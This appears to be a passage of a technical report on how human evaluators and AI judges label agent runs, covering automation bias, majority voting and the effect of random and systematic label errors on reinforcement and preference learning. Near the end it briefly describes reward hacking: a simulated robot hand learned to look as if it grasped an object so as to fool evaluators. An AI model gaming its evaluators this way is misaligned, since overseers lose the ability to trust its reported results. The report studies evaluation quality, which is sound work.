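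Becker and colleagues planted one case for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, 1,000 trajectories would need 200 planted ones, or about 67 hours of extra reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven measures Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Making people wait before answering did not solve the problem, which is a reason to doubt that a delay on the "approve" button would.

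For mammograms, a second reader is better proven than planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. In that study, a second reader who could not see the first reader's verdict found 82 cancers beyond the 616 already found, but also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

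Removing trivial prompts would reduce habitual approval and make violations less rare among the remaining prompts. Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. But in a simulation with an assumed level of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

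The time saved could be spent on better prompts. Hossain and colleagues found that a prompt summarising the combined effect of the agent's steps cut approval of unsafe requests from 55% to 24%, but raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the researchers could not establish that the summary worked better than a plain log.

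The same approach could shorten the queue of 1,000 trajectories. If a filter removed 90% of the acceptable runs and kept all ten violations, violations would make up 9% of the remaining 109 runs. But if the filter discarded two of the violations, the evaluator would still miss about one of the other eight, even if their miss rate fell from 30% to 12%. In total, about three violations would be missed, the same as without the filter.

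## Judging with an AI's verdict in view

Besides filtering which runs an evaluator reads, an AI judge can change what the evaluator concludes by drafting labels, flagging suspect steps, summarising the log, or giving its own verdict after the evaluator has decided. Each of these can reveal an error the evaluator would have missed or introduce a new one.

### Four arrangements

In the example of the agent that bought the headphones with an unrequested warranty, an AI judge's draft label of "failure, unrequested warranty" would alert the evaluator to a charge they might have overlooked. But if the judge drafts "success", an evaluator who skims the run may leave the label unchanged, and so may the next evaluator.

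A flag on the warranty click would make a false acceptance unlikely. But a flag on a harmless step can cause a false rejection, and an evaluator who checks only flagged steps will miss errors in the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both problems in aviation and task monitoring, where people overlook faults that an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. This over-reliance is usually called automation bias.

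Summaries influence evaluators less directly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave such summaries to the students who labelled *LongRCA Bench*, but required them to base their labels on the original log. A summary can lead an evaluator to an early event they would not otherwise have reached, but it can also omit the event or repeat the agent's mistake as fact. In the travel example, a summary that mentioned "a room at $317 for two nights" would hide the misread price. The students still often chose different steps, so the summaries did not push them all towards one answer.

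If the AI's verdict comes last, researchers have the evaluator's first verdict on record and can count the changes in each direction.

| What the AI judge does | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can plant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the labels | Any fault that the draft names | A wrong label that several evaluators leave in place |
| Flags suspect steps | Faults at flagged steps | False alarms that evaluators accept, and faults they miss at unflagged steps |
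| Summarises the log | Events buried in a long run | Missing events, and false claims by the agent that the summary repeats |
| Shows its verdict afterwards | Faults that the evaluator missed at first | A right verdict that the evaluator changes to a wrong one |

### The second stage of CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues' contractors first judged the runs alone. They then saw the AI judge's outcome verdict, rubric scores and reasoning, and said whether they agreed.

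The evaluators changed 34 outcome verdicts, or 16.6% of the total. They changed 31 from success to failure after the AI judge had reported a failure, and two from failure to success after it had reported a success. Only one change went against the judge. Of the 25 changes to process verdicts, 24 moved toward the judge's verdict.

| Comparison | Percent agreement before | After | Kappa before | After |
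|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors and AI judge, outcome | 79 | 91 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Contractors and AI judge, process | 74 | 78 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two contractors, outcome | 79.6 | 82.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Two contractors, process | 72.8 | 72.8 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The published rates imply that the contractors' majority vote accepted 29 of the 106 runs at first and 17 afterwards, while the AI judge accepted 15. The number of runs that only the contractors accepted fell from 18 to 6, and the number that only the judge accepted stayed at 4.

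The contractors disagreed on the outcome of 21 of 103 runs before seeing the AI's verdict and 18 afterwards. Rosset and colleagues call this a slight improvement, even though kappa fell because failures had become more common. Both changes are too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

The contractors changed 34 verdicts, but the number of disputes fell by only three. A changed verdict settles or starts a dispute only if the other contractor's verdict stays the same. If both change, the contractors agree or disagree as before. So the changes must have started nearly as many disputes as they settled, or many of them came in pairs, but the published totals do not show which.

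The changed labels also make the AI judge look better. Its kappa with the contractors' first outcome labels was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two contractors. With the labels they gave after reading its verdicts, its kappa was 0.58, averaged over three runs of the judge. Rosset and colleagues report this second figure and conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The same comparison also scored two rival AI judges against labels that people had revised after reading a competitor's reasons.

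### Corrected, or deferring?

The AI judge may have corrected the contractors' mistakes. One contractor rechecked the screenshots of a run after reading the judge's reasons, and learned from another run that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". The contractors still overruled the judge on about ten runs. If they had all adopted its verdicts, they would have agreed with each other on every run.

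Labels from the in-house experts give this reading weak support. The AI judge rejected 32% of the runs those experts had called successful. It rejected 62% of the runs the contractors first called successful, but only 35% of those they called successful after revising their labels, so the revised labels look more like the experts'. The support is weak because Rosset and colleagues had developed the judge against the experts' labels and the two groups judged different tasks.

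The contractors may instead have deferred to the judge. Nearly every change they made was toward its verdict, and they had read a detailed argument for that verdict and none against it. Some of the judge's rejections were probably wrong. The published rates imply that the experts had accepted about 26 of the 84 in-house runs it rejected. An evaluator who always deferred to this judge would therefore change some correct acceptances to false rejections.

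Showing evaluators some deliberately wrong verdicts could reveal whether they check the evidence or defer to the AI. Evaluators would first label runs that have reliable reference labels, then see a right verdict on some and a wrong one on others, each with plausible reasons. Those who check the evidence would change their labels mainly after right verdicts, while those who defer would change them about equally often after both. A control group should reread the runs without a verdict, because a second look alone may correct some errors.

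### Tests with wrong AI answers

No one appears to have tried this test on people judging agent runs, but researchers have run similar tests on other material. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and four of the last seven were wrong.

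Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the labelling rules. Judging one correct figure required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers got it right. An evaluator of agent runs would probably also catch a misquoted price in an AI judge's verdict more readily than a misapplied rule about permission.

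All the workers saw a suggested figure, so the study does not show how many of these errors they would have made alone. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, with little effect on overall accuracy. A project that asks evaluators for an explanation only when they disagree with the AI judge would similarly make it easier to agree.

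Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct ones. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make workers more careful later, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect.

Other studies included people who worked without AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used mistakes the AI had actually made. On 46 questions the AI answered correctly, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On 76 questions it answered wrongly, people were right 24.6% of the time with its answers and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

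The AI's wrong answers did not make people less accurate, but people already got four in five of those questions wrong, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Participants also adopted the AI's wrong answer more than half the time. Two people who would have made different mistakes may then make the same one, which raises their agreement but not their accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. When the AI was wrong, seeing its full output led people to make more errors than they made without help. Showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this effect. Search results alone neither helped nor misled people, possibly because they ignored them.

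Assistance that does not mislead evaluators may therefore be of little use to them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in AI judges. A false claim from an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence, but suppressing the influence of such claims could also remove helpful corrections. Telling human evaluators to ignore the AI's verdict could likewise make them miss helpful corrections.

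### Editing a draft

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that assessors wrote from scratch with labels they edited from a draft, which shows how much a draft affects agreement. The assessors decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an answer from a system that searches for documents and cites them.

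| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o (estimated) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o says "full", assessor says "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The two conditions used different topics, so the draft may not account for the whole increase. Most of the increase came from cases where either the assessor or GPT-4o might have chosen "partial support". Assessors disagreed completely with a "full support" label about as often in both conditions, so they seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label mainly in close cases.

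An independent person then relabelled 537 of the disagreements without seeing a draft. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of those from the first condition and 52% of those from the second, but with the original assessors on only 31% and 37%. The assessors had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle of a passage. By this person's standard, the labels would have been better if the assessors had followed GPT-4o more often.

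But the re-check covered only disagreements between assessors and GPT-4o. If an assessor accepted a wrong draft, the result counted as agreement and could not enter the sample. Finding errors caused by the drafts would require re-checking labels on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed.

In *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels for failed coding-agent runs, with supporting evidence. Two people then independently reviewed each of the 1,184 runs and chose the final labels. These covered the cause of the failure and when the first sign of trouble appeared, the decisive error happened and the run became unrecoverable. Kappa between the two people was 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels.

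That agreement is high for such questions, since the students working on *LongRCA Bench* rarely chose the same step. The coding runs were shorter, with a mean of 42 steps rather than 156, which may partly explain this, but the shared drafts could also have raised agreement. The study's description of its procedure mentions no runs that people labelled without a draft, and it does not report how often people changed the drafts.

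A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong, each reviewer independently leaves 70% of the wrong ones in place, and reviewers make no other mistakes. Both reviewers then accept a wrong draft on 9.8% of runs (0.20 × 0.70²), and they disagree on 8.4% (0.20 × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30). They agree on 91.6% of runs, although each is wrong on 14%. Anyone who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would estimate an error rate of only 4.4% from the same agreement.

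Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate the quality of their labels when they have seen the same suggestions. A project could check for this by having people label a random sample of runs without seeing the AI's draft labels. If people's labels match the AI's more closely when they have seen the drafts, the project would still need a reliable reference to tell whether the drafts made those labels more or less accurate.

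### Checking flags

The data scientists in *Counsel* rejected 287 (25%) of the 1,131 AI judges' flags that Pisupati and colleagues collected, and found the explanation wrong or inadequate in another 289. They rejected 41% of the flags from GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, compared with 16% from the same model with high effort and 13% from Qwen3. They had more information than the judges, who saw each run only up to the step they were judging. Later steps can show that an apparent mistake was a reasonable start.

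The published alpha of 0.78 comes from the 15 of 225 runs that all three people labelled, or about 75 flags at the average of five per run. It measures whether they agreed about the flags, not whether they would have found the same errors unaided. They could also have agreed because they all trusted the same convincing explanation.

Nobody reviewed the steps that no judge had flagged, so comparing the judges shows only some of what they missed. On the data-science runs, people confirmed the location of 48 flags from GPT-OSS-120B with high effort and 34 from Qwen3. Qwen3 therefore missed at least 14 faulty steps.

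In the industrial audit by Badave and colleagues, people reviewed every run, including those that the AI judge had passed. They found hallucinations in 12 of the 47 runs it had passed, which a review limited to flagged runs would have missed. They also rejected its finding in 36 of the 177 runs it had flagged. The judge was especially poor at spotting references to things absent from the earlier log, identifying only 3 of the 17 runs in which people found them.

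One group of reviewers agreed with the AI judge on 64.9% of runs, and another on 59.7%. Agreement on whether a run contained any hallucination was higher, at 78.6% overall, so the lower figures probably also reflect disagreements about the type and location of hallucinations. As with the iPhone benchmark, the similar rates do not show that the two groups agreed with each other, though Badave and colleagues take them as a sign of consistent standards.

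These reviews also may not have been fully independent. Badave and colleagues describe the reviewers as blind to the judge's output, but each reviewer's file contained the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. The many disagreements make wholesale copying unlikely, but a reviewer could have glanced at the verdict before deciding a close case. Software that reveals the verdict only after the reviewer has saved a first label would prevent this and preserve both labels for comparison.

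## What random label errors do to training

Errors that remain after these checks enter training along with the correct labels. How much harm they do depends partly on how the developer uses the labels, and there are three common uses.

In reinforcement learning, a label serves as a reward. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the behaviour in rewarded attempts more likely. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate only the approved runs. In preference learning, evaluators choose the better of two runs, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model scores any run, and that score serves as the reward.

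Random errors are the simplest to analyse because the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the run truly succeeded. An evaluator who overlooks one in ten unrequested warranties makes random errors if they are equally likely to overlook any of them. If they mostly overlook warranties that the agent doesn't report, the agent can learn not to report them, and the formulas for random errors no longer apply.

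### How errors shrink the reward

Let r be 1 for a run that truly succeeded and 0 for one that failed. Evaluators approve a failed run with probability a, the false acceptance rate, and reject a successful run with probability b, the false rejection rate. A successful run therefore earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a failed run earns it with probability a. Together:

expected observed reward = (1 − b)r + a(1 − r) = a + (1 − a − b)r

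*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for errors by automatic checkers. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.10, successful runs receive an average reward of 0.90 and failed runs 0.05. The difference is 0.85, compared with 1 under perfect labels.

This difference is J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 0 if evaluators approve failed runs as often as successful ones, and negative if they approve failed runs more often. The constant a does little harm by itself when training compares attempts at the same task, because it raises the expected reward of every attempt equally.

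The smaller J is, the more labels the developer needs. Suppose the agent has two ways of buying headphones, and one succeeds slightly more often. Label errors multiply the observed difference between their success rates by J, while the random scatter in each rate falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect the difference as reliably as with error-free labels, the developer needs about 1/J² times as many labels, which is 1.4 times as many when J is 0.85, four times when J is 0.5 and 11 times when J is 0.3.

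This rule assumes that errors barely change the variance of the labels, which is reasonable when roughly half the runs succeed. It fails when success is rare, because even a low rate of false acceptances can then produce more false successes than real ones. If 1% of runs succeed, a 5% false acceptance rate alone multiplies the number of labels needed by about six, while a 5% false rejection rate alone increases it by only about 5%, even though J is 0.95 in both cases.

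Some training methods make rare false acceptances more harmful. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, examines a method that gives successes more weight when few attempts at a task succeed. A single false acceptance on a hard task can then receive the largest possible weight.

### Selecting runs to imitate

Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 runs, and evaluators have the same error rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. They approve 180 of the successful runs and 40 of the 800 failed ones. The developer therefore trains on 220 runs, 40 of which (18%) are failures.

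The share of failures depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. The table uses the same error rates throughout.

| True success rate | Successful runs approved, per 1,000 | Failed runs approved, per 1,000 | Failures among approved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |

J is a poor guide to this use of labels. An evaluator who never approves a failure but rejects 15% of successes has a J of 0.85 and supplies only successful examples. One who approves 15% of failures and never rejects a success has the same J, but at a 20% success rate, 37.5% of the runs they approve are failures. The ratio (1 − b)/a matters instead, because selecting approved runs multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by this amount. Halving the false acceptance rate in the original example would cut the share of failures from 18%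 to 10%, while eliminating false rejections would only cut it to 17%.

AI judges can leave more failures in the training set. Of the judges Lù and colleagues tested, the one with the highest precision approved 83.1% of successful web-agent runs, but 30% of the runs it approved were failures. If 27% of the test runs succeeded, as in the whole dataset, it approved about 13% of the failed runs.

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person read only the approved runs. In the original example, that takes 220 extra readings for 1,000 runs. If the second reader has the same error rates and errs independently, they approve 162 of the 180 successes and 2 of the 40 failures. The share of failures among approved runs falls from 18% to about 1%, and the developer loses 18 good runs.

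Selection can help even without this step, because 82% of the approved runs succeeded, compared with 20% of the agent's original runs. If the retrained agent also succeeded 82% of the time, which is optimistic, only about 1% of the runs approved by the same evaluators in the next round would be failures.

### Preference pairs

In preference learning, an evaluator makes a random error by recording the opposite of the choice they would have made after a careful reading. Suppose 90% of careful evaluators would prefer run A to run B, and 10% of recorded choices are the wrong way round. The observed preference for A is then

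0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

Reward models usually turn a preference p into a score difference by taking its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 2.20 for 90% and 1.52 for 82%, so a reward model that fits the recorded choices perfectly would make the score gap between the two runs almost a third too small.

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
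|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Randomly flipped labels don't reverse a preference on average unless more than half the labels are flipped. But they shrink strong preferences much more than weak ones, because with 10% of labels flipped, no recorded preference can exceed 90% on average. This can distort a score that combines several qualities. If nearly everyone prefers a slow, careful run to a fast one that deletes the user's files, the fitted gap between the two runs will be less than half its true size, and a few weaker preferences for speed could outweigh it.

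### One label or three?

A developer can reduce errors by having three people label each run and taking the majority verdict. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028

Having three people label each run cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but the two extra labels could have gone to new runs. Each run counts as J² of a perfectly labelled one, which is 0.80² = 0.64 with one label and 0.944² = 0.89 with three. If runs cost nothing, 3,000 labels are worth 1,920 perfectly labelled runs when the developer spreads them over 3,000 runs, but only 891 when three people label each of 1,000 runs.

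The answer changes when trajectories are expensive. If a new trajectory costs as much as c labels, one run costs c + 1 with a single label and c + 3 with three. Three labels give more for the money when

0.89 / (c + 3) > 0.64 / (c + 1)

which holds when c is more than about 4.1. At the $12.66 per record that the *TRAIL* researchers paid their annotators, a new trajectory would have to cost about $52.

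A third label is needed only when the first two differ, which happens in 18% of runs at these error rates. Collecting it only in those cases gives the same verdicts as labeling every run three times but takes 2.18 labels per run on average, so it becomes worthwhile at a much lower trajectory cost.

| Procedure | Labels per run | Error rate | J² | Pays when a trajectory costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
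| One label | 1 | 10% | 0.64 | – |
| Three labels, majority | 3 | 2.8% | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 2.18 | 2.8% | 0.89 | 2.0 labels |
| Three labels, half of each person's errors shared | 3 | 5.8% | 0.78 | 8.0 labels |

In the last row, all three people mislabel the same 5% of runs, and each independently mislabels another 5%. A vote cannot correct the shared errors, so the extra labels help much less. The comparison assumes that false acceptances and false rejections are equally common and that the developer can always get more trajectories of the same kind. A developer with only a few hundred suitable tasks may do better with repeated labels. The J² measure does not apply to selecting runs for imitation, where a second reading of the approved runs is often worth the money.

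Random errors partly cancel out over many runs in training, but they distort results measured against a reference set, so single labels are not justified there. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, an evaluator who makes no mistakes will appear to be wrong 10% of the time. One who is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) if the two sets of errors are independent. Adding more runs to the reference set makes these figures more precise but no closer to the evaluators' true error rates.

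Adjudication is also practical for the reference runs because there are fewer of them. Collecting two extra labels for each of 500 reference runs requires 1,000 labels, while doing the same for 10,000 training runs requires 20,000. Discussion can reveal errors that a vote cannot, for example when the one person who noticed the warranty shows it to the two who missed it.

### Experiments with random errors

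*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of wrong rewards and finds none that trained agents on long tasks to measure the effect of judging errors. Most of the evidence comes from language models that solve mathematics or programming problems. A program checks each answer, and researchers deliberately change some of its verdicts before training. They then test the trained model with the correct checker.

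In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They ran the training five times at each combination of error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
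| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was 0 and lost almost all its ability when J was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as J is positive. In their mathematical model, training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5, whereas the 1/J² rule gives a fourfold increase in labels. The increase is smaller in their model because it averages over so many attempts that chance variation disappears.

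In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas favour training without false rejections at that stage, the opposite of what they observed. The way their training method scales rewards offers a better explanation. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The learning signal is therefore J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

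At the starting success rate, only 13% of answers are correct, so false rejections leave nearly all rewards at 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small and the few rewarded answers stand out, which makes the signal about 2.3 times as strong with 70% false rejections as with 70% false acceptances. When most answers are correct, the signal is stronger with false acceptances, and at a success rate of 80% it would be about 1.8 times as strong.

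This may explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, where false rejections reduced accuracy faster than false acceptances. The researchers trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Such models probably solve these problems much more often than Rad and colleagues' model solved its programming problems. False acceptances would then do more harm when an agent rarely succeeds, and false rejections when it usually succeeds.

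The two studies also differ on whether more computation can make up for errors. In the GSM8K experiments, generating more answers per problem brought rapidly diminishing gains, and results were still worse than with error-free training. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 training steps, so their experiments don't show whether the models trained with wrong rewards would have caught up.

Developers often add a penalty during training for moving too far from the original model. Random label errors shrink the reward but leave this penalty unchanged, so the trained model stays closer to the original. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this lowers the final success rate, and Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result when the penalty is added. In the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered the success rate by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the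 model and task. Gupta and Joshi note that these experiments left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Errors within a group of attempts

Label errors with the same J can harm training by different amounts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on 374 short Python problems and scored them mainly by the share of tests their programs passed. In one setup, they reversed the rewards for all attempts at a problem together. In the other, they decided separately for each attempt whether to reverse its reward. With a 10% chance of reversal, J is 0.8 in both cases.

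| Errors in training | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All attempts at a problem reversed together, 10% of the time | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Each attempt reversed separately, 10% of the time | 86.3 | 83.5 |

When all of a group's rewards are reversed together, the comparison between its attempts is exactly backwards in 10% of groups and correct in the other 90%. Errors made separately on each attempt distort the comparison in many more groups. For example, if one of eight attempts succeeded, a single false acceptance gives a failed attempt as much credit as the successful one. The figures for separate errors come from two training runs for Qwen3 and one for GLM4, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

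When whole groups were reversed, Qwen3's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of its score with error-free training at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so that error rate may still cause a moderate loss.

Separate errors are probably closer to how people mislabel, because an evaluator who misreads a task is unlikely to get every verdict backwards. The evaluator is more likely to reject or approve every attempt. All the rewards in the group are then equal, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

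Ordinary false rejections can have this effect too. In *TinyV* (2025), an automatic checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of mathematics problems early in training, while a language model did so for 35%. For the remaining 15% of problems, the model being trained had produced a correct answer but received no credit.

### How many errors are too many?

The error rate that training can tolerate varies by model. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was then 0.4, where the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

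Some studies change the answer key instead of reversing rewards, which has a different effect. If the key contains a wrong answer that the model never gives, the model earns no reward on that problem, whether its answer is right or wrong. Replacing 60% of the key with such answers gives a false rejection rate of 60%, a false acceptance rate near 0 and a J of about 0.4. This fits *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), in which a model still trained well when 60% of its problems had random wrong answers in the key. At 90%, it did worse than a model trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

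A wrong label does more harm when it matches an answer the model gives, because training then rewards that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such noisy labels "active" and those that only waste data "inactive". On a question with an active wrong label, evaluators would in effect reject every correct answer and accept a particular mistake. J is then negative for that question even if it is positive on average.

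Two studies of training on a model's own mistakes reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common mistake. Most results stayed close to those from error-free training when up to 30% of answers were wrong, and for Qwen models on mathematics and science this held up to 70%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of error. Training a Qwen model on its own mistakes lowered its score by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

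This conflict is partly about what counts as a small loss, since a drop of a point or two can be considered "close" in one study and harmful in another. Some earlier evidence that training tolerates wrong labels also came from faulty data. Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers from previous work and found that 16.4% were or might be correct.

Zhu and Kang also provide rare evidence on human errors. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained mistakes. Five models trained on the original tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The errors were in reference queries rather than verdicts on agents, and they were probably not random, since ambiguous questions caused some of them.

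Results from Qwen models may also make training look more tolerant of label errors than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards, for which J is 0, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families, and one suggested explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

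### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can undo the average effect of random errors by replacing each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

If evaluators approve a fraction a of failed runs and reject a fraction b of successful ones, the expected observed reward is a + Jr, where r is the true reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) and J = 1 − a − b. Subtracting a from each observed reward and dividing by J therefore gives a corrected reward with an expected value of r. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.10, an approval becomes a reward of 1.12 and a rejection becomes −0.06. Individual labels are still wrong as often as before, but on average successful runs now earn 1 and failed runs earn 0.

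Dividing by J adds no information, because it enlarges the random scatter along with the useful difference, so the developer still needs more labels. The correction mainly helps by restoring the reward's strength relative to a fixed penalty, or by balancing tasks with different error rates. With GRPO, the developer must also apply it after the usual scaling of the group's rewards, which would otherwise cancel it.

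El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, then used those rates to correct for the errors. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code, compared with using the same reward models uncorrected.

If the developer uses the wrong error rates, the difference in reward between success and failure becomes J/J′, where J′ is the estimate of J. Underestimating the errors leaves this difference too small. Overestimating them makes the rewards too large, which can make training unstable. Suppose a developer measures a and b on 100 failed and 100 successful runs with reliable labels. If the true J is 0.85, the estimate will usually fall between 0.78 and 0.92, and the corrected difference will be within about 10% of its proper size. If a and b are both 40%, J is 0.20 and the estimate could range from 0.06 to 0.34. The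 corrected difference could then be about 40% too small or about three times its proper size. If J is negative but the estimate is positive, the correction strengthens training in the wrong direction.

Knowing the exact average error rates is not always enough. In a test where half the problems had wrong answers, Zhu and Kang gave a related correction method the true error rates, but it still did not consistently do better than ordinary training. The method assumed the same error rates for every answer of a given kind, but the errors were concentrated in particular questions.

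The same correction works for preferences, with the flip rate ε in place of both a and b. A recorded preference q becomes (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), so 82% with a flip rate of 10% becomes 0.72 / 0.80, or 90%. The table shows the corrected value of that 82% when the developer assumes other flip rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference | Score gap (true value 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 1.52 |
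| 5% | 85.6% | 1.78 |
| 10% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 15% | 95.7% | 3.11 |
| 18% | 100% | Infinite |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If L(A, B) is the training loss when the label favours A, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

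The denominator reaches 0 when half the labels are flipped, because the labels then carry no information about which run is better. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* develops corrected losses for both reward models and DPO.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which correcting for a known flip rate removed most of the damage from random flips. Error was the distance between the fitted and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. Ordinary DPO's error was 0.251 higher than that of the paper's own method, which gives less weight to suspicious labels. With the known-rate correction, DPO's error was only 0.026 higher. When flips depended on features of the responses, correction still helped, but less: the difference was 0.141 for ordinary DPO and 0.030 for corrected DPO. The researchers tuned every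 method on clean data, which a developer with only human labels may not have.

Random errors in the reference set would make the correction too strong. If evaluators flip 10% of choices and the reference choices also contain 10% random flips, the two will disagree 18% of the time. If a developer uses 18% as the flip rate, the correction will turn the 82% preference into certainty. When the rate is uncertain, a low estimate is safer. With a true rate of 10%, assuming 5% makes the score gap 0.42 too small, while assuming 15% makes it 0.91 too large.

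## What systematic label errors do to training

Label errors are systematic when they depend on a feature of the agent's behaviour. For example, if raters approve too many runs that end with a confident report, training makes such reports more common, and the errors become more common too. Correcting for an average error rate does little good when the agent can learn to cause the errors in this way.

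OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. More comparisons of the original clips would not have helped, because the clips did not show whether the hand was touching the object.

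### A false claim that earns 0.4

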